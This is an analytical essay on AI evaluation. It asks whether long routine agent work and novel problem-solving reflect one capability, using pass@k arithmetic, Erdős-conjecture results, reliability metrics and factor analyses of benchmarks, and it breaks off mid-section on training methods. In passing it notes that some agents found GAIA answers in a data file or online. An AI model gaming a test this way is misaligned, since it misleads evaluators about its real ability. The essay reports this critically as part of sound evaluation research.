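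A system can solve a novel problem without any agent revising its assumptions. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of starting from the right assumption, and attempts that start from a wrong one never recover. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one starts correctly is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An agent halfway through a company's accounts has only one set of books and one history, so it has to notice its own mistake. Success on open problems is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can revise its assumptions than it seems, at least when the success took many attempts.

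Pakhomov and colleagues added a truthful note that exposed an agent's saved error, much as a proof assistant exposes a faulty step, and it helped. This suggests that agents fail partly because they don't notice their errors, which a good checker can point out. That doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because the agents still got about a third of the items wrong, although many of them also ran out of steps.

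There is therefore a strong case that multi-day work and novel problems draw on the same ability to revise assumptions. Both require it, and the apparent difference may come from extra attempts and better checkers. The case is weaker for keeping constraints. An agent told not to email a client needs no insight to obey, but it must remember the instruction at the right moment. The gap between Gemini and Astra suggests that models of similar ability can differ in how reliably they do this. A fair test would keep the rule in the context window for the whole job, so that it could not be lost in a summary, and compare how often models break it with and without a reminder just before it applies.

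## Does the difference lie in how success is counted?

People judge discovery by the best attempt and routine work by the worst, so a single ability could look like two. This difference in counting explains much of the contrast between solved conjectures and failed errands. How much it explains depends on facts, such as the number of failed attempts, that companies often omit when they announce mathematical results.

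### One ability under two standards

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving an open problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker recognises any correct solution. Its chance of solving the problem within 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Now suppose the same agent has 20 routine tasks to do, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all of them right is

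0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A single attempt is 18 times as likely to succeed on a routine task as on an open problem, even though these two results alone make the agent look better at open problems. To have a 64% chance of finishing all 20 tasks correctly, the agent would have to get each one right about 97.8% of the time.

A good checker would shrink this gap without any change to the agent. If somebody caught every error before it did harm and let the agent try once more, the agent would succeed at each task 99% of the time and at all 20 tasks in 82% of runs. A retry could work for a draft spreadsheet, but not for an email that has already reached the client.

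The calculations assume that every attempt at the same kind of work has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. For example, two models could both succeed half the time on average, but one has a 50% chance on every task, while the other always completes a third of the tasks, completes another third half the time and never completes the rest.

| | 50% chance on every task | Split into always, half the time and never |
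|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in three attempts (pass@3) | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Three successes in three attempts (pass^3) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| At least one success in unlimited attempts | 100% | 66.7% |

Changing the standard moves the uniform model's score by 75 percentage points and the split model's by 25. METR's results for GPT-5 look more like the split model, and so do GPT-6 Astra's repeated runs on ShellBench. If that is typical, how success is counted matters less than the 64% and 12% figures suggest, because extra attempts don't help with a problem that the model can never solve.

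### Ten solutions and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten open problems, in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. An internal version of Astra had produced the arguments. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra translated each argument into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no placeholders for unproved steps.

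So there is good reason to think the proofs are valid, but their novelty is less certain. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether the conclusion follows.

OpenAI's account also doesn't say how many attempts the model made or which problems it failed to solve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it hasn't disclosed how many. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if the model tried 20 problems, but only 5% if it tried 200. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes the same complaint about most of the public evidence, saying that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave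 out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

eWeek also reports a claim by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge that the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. If he is right, those solutions weren't rare strokes of luck. But a set of problems that another AI has already solved is a favourable sample.

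### A list chosen in advance

A fairer test fixes the list of problems before anyone knows which ones a model can solve. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help.

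A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. If Alpöge's claim is right, the Claude results suggest that a model's apparent ability depends heavily on who chooses the problems, although this test was also harder because it required a Lean proof within a $300 budget.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with bigger budgets or a different harness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the results of these extra attempts don't count as a benchmark score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

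| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1: how large the biggest number in a set must be if all its subsets have different totals | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: whether a network that two colours almost suffice for can need infinitely many | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: how many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: how many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
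| 571: which growth rates can occur when a network must avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, Astra would probably have solved about 13 of the 61 conjectures at least once, and six successes out of six on one conjecture would have been almost impossible. Astra's results on open problems are therefore split, like its results on errands.

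Astra would have passed on conjectures 74 and 126 even if every attempt had to succeed. It also seems to have reached each result in more than one way. After a first, superficial look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also contained three. A model can evidently be reliable at a novel problem, even over runs of 5 to 19 hours. This is evidence against the idea that AI makes discoveries only by trying until it gets lucky.

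Extra attempts and money did matter for the other three. Astra disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but doing so cost $405, over the $300 limit, so the result doesn't count toward the official score. And a few attempts can't distinguish conjectures that Astra can never solve from those it would solve occasionally. If it had a 5% chance of solving a conjecture, three attempts would all fail 86% of the time.

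Reporting only successes can make the work look much cheaper than it was. The cheapest successful runs on the five conjectures cost $1,586 in total, less than 1% of what Epoch spent. Someone who counted only those runs could truthfully report a cost of about $320 per proof. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten solutions may or may not include failed runs. Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each problem, and also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems had cost that much and remained unsolved.

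By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release by OpenAI that month. The success rate on the same list is thus 3%, 7% or 25%, depending on the budget, the number of attempts and who may take part. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the October release as 722 papers on 372 open problems, which is again a count of successes without a count of failures. The successes were also provisional. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report from 8 October that OpenAI had withdrawn preprints from the release.

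### What repeated attempts gain from a checker

Each "single" attempt in this benchmark could contain many tries, because the agent could revise its proof whenever Lean rejected it, until its money ran out. An office agent usually stops when it judges its work finished. So two scores that each allow one attempt per task may still count success differently.

Extra tries are only as useful as the checker that chooses between them. Suppose the agent solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

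p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts can't raise the result. With p at 5%, the limits are:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts (f) | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |

If the agent has only 20 attempts, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers lowers its chance of ending with a correct solution from 64% to about 45%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts only make it more likely that the checker will accept a wrong answer. The chance of that reaches 64% after 20 attempts.

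Lean comes close to the top row of the table. In Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up, the checking software runs apart from the agent, requires a proof of exactly the stated conjecture and verifies every step from scratch. But a model may find a correct argument and still fail the check because it can't express the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, and a later translation into Lean was 1.2 million lines long. Astra's score of two in 68 may therefore understate its ability to solve novel problems.

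Other checkers are weaker. One earlier benchmark of open problems used a custom program to check each answer, and two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions well enough. Human experts also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presents attempts at all ten problems in a set that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

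Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. A manager could read every email that an agent drafts, but that might take nearly as long as writing them. Without an outside check, the agent has to recognise its own failures, and agents do this poorly.

### Counting every run on ordinary tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability doesn't simply follow from capability. They divide it into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics:

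- Consistency is how similar the results, actions and costs are when an agent repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well its success rate survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but they left out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys. With a wrong answer key, an agent that gets a task right every time can look as if it always fails.

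Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They also found a gap between pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. But any agent that sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails it will show such a gap, so the gap isn't evidence of a second capability.

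Their measure of outcome consistency shows how hard it is to separate reliability from accuracy. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, the score is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. Over many runs, the uniform model described earlier would score 0 and the split model 0.67, although both succeed half the time. The same team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, at Princeton University, lists one agent with 16.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.80, and another with 50.3% accuracy and a consistency of 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones and suggested that large models have more ways to solve a task. Small models may also look consistent because they reliably fail.

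The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 80% of the time and has a consistency of 0.85. If it had an 80% chance of success on every task, its consistency over five runs would be only about 0.49. So on most tasks it must either succeed every time or fail every time, as Astra seems to do with errands and conjectures.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on the scale. From the least to the most reliable agent in the tracker, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points, while the reliability score rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference is smaller when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score, since the failure rate drops by 70% and the shortfall in reliability by 58%. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy gives much the same order as ranking them by reliability (rank correlation of about 0.88), although the most accurate agent is only third on reliability.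 Some of this agreement is built in, because agents that fail less often can more easily score well on predictability.

The Princeton team still found that accuracy had risen faster than reliability after it fixed two problems in its evaluation and added newer models. An early version of the consistency metric gave zero to any task whose five runs didn't all agree, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a data file or online. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the model that solved Erdős's conjectures is also unusually reliable.

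Two of the findings don't depend on whether people count the best attempt or the worst. First, agents usually coped well with faulty tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Second, agents were poor at telling their own successes from their failures. Given one success and one failure, the tracker's agents were more confident about the success between 54% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect judgment. The most accurate agent had one of the two lowest scores. If an agent like that made 20 attempts at a report, its confidence would be little help in choosing the best one.

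### When the better model changes

The way success is counted can change how models rank only if their chances of success vary from task to task. If each model had the same chance on every task, pass@k and pass^k would both rise with that chance and would rank the models in the same order. In the earlier example, the uniform model scores higher on pass@3 and the split model scores higher on pass^3. So if one model is best at discovery and another at routine work, this is evidence of two capabilities only if success is counted the same way for both kinds of work.

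In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The tasks ranged from those that take a person five minutes or less to those that take at least two hours. With the standard harness, average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

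Most of that decline had occurred by tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, where success was 50.5%. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. On a scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight actions from an agent.

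Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are about four times as long as the shortest ones, so they predict a 33% success rate, and the actual rate was 22%. But the shortest tasks take people at most five minutes, so the longer tasks could easily be eight times as long, in which case the prediction would be 11% and the model would have done better than predicted.

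Another of their results follows largely from arithmetic. They report that the strongest models' results vary much more on longer tasks, and they treat this as a sign of capability. Pass-or-fail results with a success rate of p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate falls from 93.9% on the shorter half of the tasks to 83.2% on the longer half. That fall alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the 2.6 they measured.

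The rankings are more informative because they both use success on a single attempt, so a change between them can't come from comparing best attempts with worst ones. Khanal and colleagues call the order of models on the shortest tasks their capability rank and the order on the longest tasks their reliability rank. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, though its lead on the shortest was well within the margin of error. Qwen3 30B succeeded 75.8% of the time on the shortest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen succeeded only 34.3% of the time and Llama 54.5%.

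That 20-point gap suggests that success on short tasks doesn't fully determine success on long ones. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to sustain long work. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Llama did far better than Qwen in web research (68.2% against 27.3%), but both succeeded only about 12% of the time in programming. Llama's lead could just as easily come from skill at long searches as from skill at long tasks in general. The top four models were also the same on short and long tasks. Because Khanal and colleagues tested only open models, their results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

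Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score yet on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, at 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the software-engineering index, 164 to 167. The scoring method is unlikely to explain this reversal, since each index treats both models alike. But three points is a narrow lead, and software engineering mixes routine work with unfamiliar problems.

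## Do scores on the two kinds of task rise and fall together?

GPT-6 Astra narrowly leads Claude in mathematics and narrowly trails it in software engineering, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Comparing many models gives better evidence. The models that are best at novel problems are generally also best at long routine work, as we would expect if both depend on one ability. But we would see much the same pattern if the two abilities were unrelated and developers kept improving both. The analyses that account for this don't include tests of agents.

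### Four models and four tests

Suppose four models take four tests. Maths and puzzles contain unfamiliar problems, while errands and paperwork are long but routine. These invented scores are percentages:

| Model | Maths | Puzzles | Errands | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 75 | 85 | 55 | 65 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 85 | 75 |

C and D beat A and B on everything, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two scores rise in perfect step, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship and −1 if one falls as the other rises. A correlation matrix lists the figure for every pair of tests:

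| | Maths | Puzzles | Errands | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Puzzles | 0.90 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Errands | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Paperwork | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1 |

The correlations are all positive, but they are stronger between tests of the same kind than between tests of different kinds, because C is better at novel problems and D is better at routine work.

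A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's places on two tests, and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The models rank C, D, A, B on maths and D, C, B, A on errands. Each model moves by one place, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Here the first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 76% of the variation. People often call a component like this a general factor. The second component, which accounts for 19%, gives maths and puzzles positive weights and errands and paperwork negative ones. So a general factor can account for three-quarters of the variation even though D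 beats C by 30 points on errands and loses by 30 on puzzles.

Real models rarely all take the same tests. Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 12% on a test of difficulty 4. Epoch AI uses S-shaped curves like this one to relate scores on many benchmarks to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

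### One dimension accounts for most of the variation

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The small difference suggests that a model's score depends much more on its general ability than on the subject of the test.

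But the categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't separate novel problems from routine work. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common. With five models, swapping two pairs of neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.8.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but is used to explain only the variation that tests share. They found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variation and that no second factor was larger than random data would produce.

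Two of the ten benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, test agents. Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a computer's command line. Their correlations with the general factor were 0.83 and 0.82, which means the factor accounts for about 70% of the variation in scores on Terminal-Bench and 67% on τ-bench. It accounts for only 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This is weak evidence against a separate agentic ability, because a factor that only two tests share is hard to detect.

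Other collections of scores also have few dimensions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) hides half of the scores in a table of 16 systems and 54 benchmarks and predicts them from the rest, with a typical error of 6.3 percentage points, 46% lower than a simple baseline's. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions describe most of a table of public scores from May 2026.

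The exact number of factors is less informative than it looks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 model configurations, warns that the number of factors beyond the general one depends as much on the rule used to decide which factors to keep as on the data.

### Progress makes unrelated skills correlate

Suppose that skill at maths and skill at office work are unrelated. Each year, developers release four models: one strong at both, one weak at both, one strong only at maths and one strong only at office work. The average score on each test is 20% in the first year and rises by 20 points a year. On each test, models strong at that skill score 10 points above their year's average, and weak ones score 10 points below.

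Within any single year, the two skills have a correlation of exactly zero. But if a researcher pools several years, the correlation is

variation between years / (variation between years + variation within a year)

| Years of models in the sample | Correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

For ten unrelated skills like these, a general factor would account for 85% of the variation across four years. That is more than the 75% Haznitrama and colleagues found, so a large general factor doesn't by itself show that the tests share an ability.

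Epoch gives an example of the problem. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) can have the same effect among models released in the same year. If a company releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one will usually do better at both maths and office work, whether or not the two skills are related.

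To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight-line trend over time to 19 models' scores on each of five benchmarks and analysed how far each model was above or below the trend. The general component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains some of the agreement between these tests but probably not most of it.

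In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) controlled for each model's number of parameters, a rough guide to training compute, and the average rank correlation between 19 sets of short reasoning questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation, and argued that it mostly reflected model size. An analysis that included size and corrected for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores found two factors instead, of 41% and 36%. But making the correction without including size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the correction seems to have mattered more than size did.

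Controlling for model size can also remove too much. If larger models do better because they have more of one general ability, subtracting the effect of size removes part of that ability's effect on the scores.

Krakauer controlled for release date but not model size, and Kearns did the reverse. Neither included a test of agents in these analyses. Epoch and Haznitrama et al. included such tests but controlled for neither date nor size. So it remains unclear how closely scores on long routine work and novel problems would correlate among models of the same age and size.

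### What remains after the general factor

If there are two capabilities, one of the smaller dimensions should give long routine work and novel problems opposite weights, as in the invented table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the closest result to this. The first component captured about half of the variation in its data. The second gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates work at a software firm, and OSWorld (0.35), in which an agent operates a computer. It gave negative weights to two tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26), a set of research-level maths problems. Epoch calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

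Claudiness is only borderline significant, meaning it is barely larger than would be expected in random data. Epoch also had to fill gaps in its table with estimates from the five most similar models. The component describes a model's strengths relative to its own general level, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is good at novel maths. The five lowest-scoring models included both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

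Epoch thinks Claudiness probably reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If so, it supports the hypothesis of one capability under different conditions at least as well as the hypothesis of two capabilities, because both allow rankings to differ when developers train their models differently.

Krakauer's second component, which captured about 7% of the variation, looks like a split between routine and novel work at first. It set school-level arithmetic problems and short programming exercises against competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Krakauer describes this as execution against reasoning. But all of these tasks are short, and a difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern with only one ability. In the item response formula, suppose that a model's ability rises from 0 to 2 and then to 4:

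| Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Scores on the easy test rise mostly in the first stage, and scores on the hard test mostly in the second. Someone who looked only at the scores might think developers had worked on one skill and then another.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that the ten remaining correlations between tests averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. He took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The subtraction itself probably produces most of the negative correlation. The general component weighted the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on others, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

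The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the general component's share from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

### A model with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index from one ability to four. Their version works roughly like this:

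expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

where c is the score that guessing would earn, θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, and a₁ to a₄ are how much each ability counts on a given benchmark. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science questions and FrontierMath
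- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro
- older question answering, from tests that most recent models have never taken.

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability. That may be weaker evidence than it seems that agentic work and abstract puzzles differ, because the data also included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Compared with models, people do better on some puzzles and worse on science questions. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore describe how people differ from models rather than how models differ from one another.

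The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six scores for a typical model or group of people. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities. To get a single set, the researchers had to require that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and to assume that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, the runs gave different results when the analysis used three abilities instead of four.

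Even in the final version, four of the ten runs gave different results from the other six. The abilities were the same in all ten, but the four runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities and also shifted 18 older or smaller models. In the six majority runs, the best models of August 2026 were above every human group on scientific knowledge but only around the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work, which matches the popular impression that AI systems are excellent at science but mediocre at office work. In the other four runs, the best models were close to passing every human group on agentic work as well.

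The formula also lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one. That may be wrong for long routine work, where knowing a lot of science doesn't make up for emailing the wrong client. The researchers tried a version in which a task required every ability at once, but the analysis did not converge on an answer.

### Do tests of agents agree with one another?

If agents have a separate ability to carry out long tasks, scores on agent tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on other tests. *APTBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which general benchmarks predicted agents' scores poorly but a few models did well across agent tests. GLM-4.5, for instance, was among the leaders at both software repairs and command-line tasks. Qwen3-235B had the highest score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did worse on the command-line tasks than many models that scored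 lower on MMLU.

A ceiling effect explains part of this. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on the general tests, so small errors could change their order. On the software repairs, scores ranged from about 20 to over 60.

Scores on *AgentVQA* (2026), which uses images to test skills that agents need, have a rank correlation of 0.67 with scores on a general test of reasoning about images and 0.59 with scores on graduate-level science questions. Scores on its spatial planning section have a much higher correlation, 0.895, with scores on a test in which agents act in a simulated physical world, but those two tests also share a subject. The lower figures are not far from the 0.68 that Epoch found between benchmarks in different categories, so tests of agents may be no more distinct from other tests than maths tests are from coding tests.

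Another way to allow for general progress is to compare models that are equally good at maths. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, broke mathematical work into planning the next step, giving feedback on a partial solution, and action, which means carrying out single steps. AIME, in the table, is an American maths competition:

| Model | AIME 2025 | Planning | Feedback | Action |
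|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 53.7 |

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same AIME score but differed by almost 19 points on feedback. Llama 4 Scout solved only a tenth of the AIME problems but nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on planning and feedback. Across the seven models Kuang and colleagues compared this way, the correlation with AIME is about 0.7 for action, 0.1 for feedback and −0.2 for planning.

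Flaws in the tests may explain these results, which makes them weaker evidence for separate abilities than they appear. GLM-4.7 got only 43.5% of separate calculations right, which is hard to believe of a model that solves 95.7% of competition problems, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. When the models had to say whether a solution was correct, all of them scored between 44% and 57%, about what guessing would give. The planning scores measure agreement with a reference solution, so a model could lose marks for a different plan that works. Kuang and colleagues also chose the seven models as typical examples, and tested single steps without running any long tasks. Their results suggest that a competition score can hide differences in other skills, but provide little evidence about whether models stay reliable for days.

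### Deep and contingent worlds

Even if the general factor survived every correction for release date and size, it wouldn't show that models have one ability, because it could arise in either of two worlds that Epoch describes. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

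Suppose a company in each world releases one model a year. In the deep world, its researchers find a better training method that improves both proofs and office work. In the contingent world, one team collects maths problems, another builds simulated offices, and the company combines their work in its next release. If both companies' scores rise by the same amounts, nobody can tell from the scores which company is in which world. Larger companies in the contingent world might also have better teams of both kinds, so even among models released in the same month, those that score higher on one test could also score higher on the other.

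AI systems have sometimes been good at only one task and sometimes at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary text from the web and came to outperform specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's hard work on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

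Companies also pay for specialised training material for particular industries. They would have less need for it if a single general ability explained performance on all tasks, but they might buy it even if it helped with other tasks too.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the exceptions look more common than they are. A more direct approach is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at the other.

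### What else separates the tests

Even a clear agentic dimension might not measure the ability to handle long tasks. Agentic tests also require a model to use tools correctly, cope with software that fails, and often interpret screenshots, and its scores depend on its harness. Claudiness could reflect any of these factors.

*PACE* (2026) argues the opposite, that tests of agents add little. Fixing real software requires planning, writing code and checking it. Cheaper tests already measure all three, so they should in principle predict how well an agent will do. If those predictions are accurate, long tasks need no ability beyond these three. Inaccurate predictions could be due to the length of the tasks, but could equally be due to the tools or the harness.

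Few benchmarks isolate novelty either. Graduate-level science questions depend heavily on knowledge, and competition problems often resemble those of earlier years. In the analysis with four abilities, FrontierMath was grouped with science questions, while the abstract puzzles formed a separate dimension. Whether agentic work correlates with solving novel problems could therefore depend on which of these dimensions is used to measure novelty.

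Haznitrama and colleagues adapted some psychological tests that come closer to what is needed. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning. The player must keep to a rule while it works and drop it when it fails. Of the three tests they used, models did best on this one, and several matched people. But the player learns after every card whether the match was right, which rarely happens in office work. When weaker models failed on the version with images, they had usually found the right rule but then drifted away from it or went back to one they had already seen fail.

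Another of the tests, Raven's Progressive Matrices, asks for the missing piece of an unfamiliar pattern. Scores on the version with images barely correlated with models' average scores on standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87). This is only weak evidence that solving novel problems is separate from the general factor, because just six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, and the correlation falls to about 0.6 without Gemini 3 Pro, which did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than the others. The image puzzles may also measure how well a model reads pictures as much as how well it reasons about unfamiliar patterns, since the highest score came from Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model designed to handle images, and GPT-5 did much worse.

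## Can one be improved while the other stands still?

A correlation between scores on multi-day work and scores on novel problems could come from a shared ability or from developers working on each kind of task separately. A better test is to change only a model's training, or only its harness, and measure both scores again. If one score doesn't change, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short training run may have only small effects, which a test of 100 questions can easily miss.

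### Practice with automatic marking

A common way to train models to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each practice problem several times, a program marks every attempt right or wrong, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A widely used version, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

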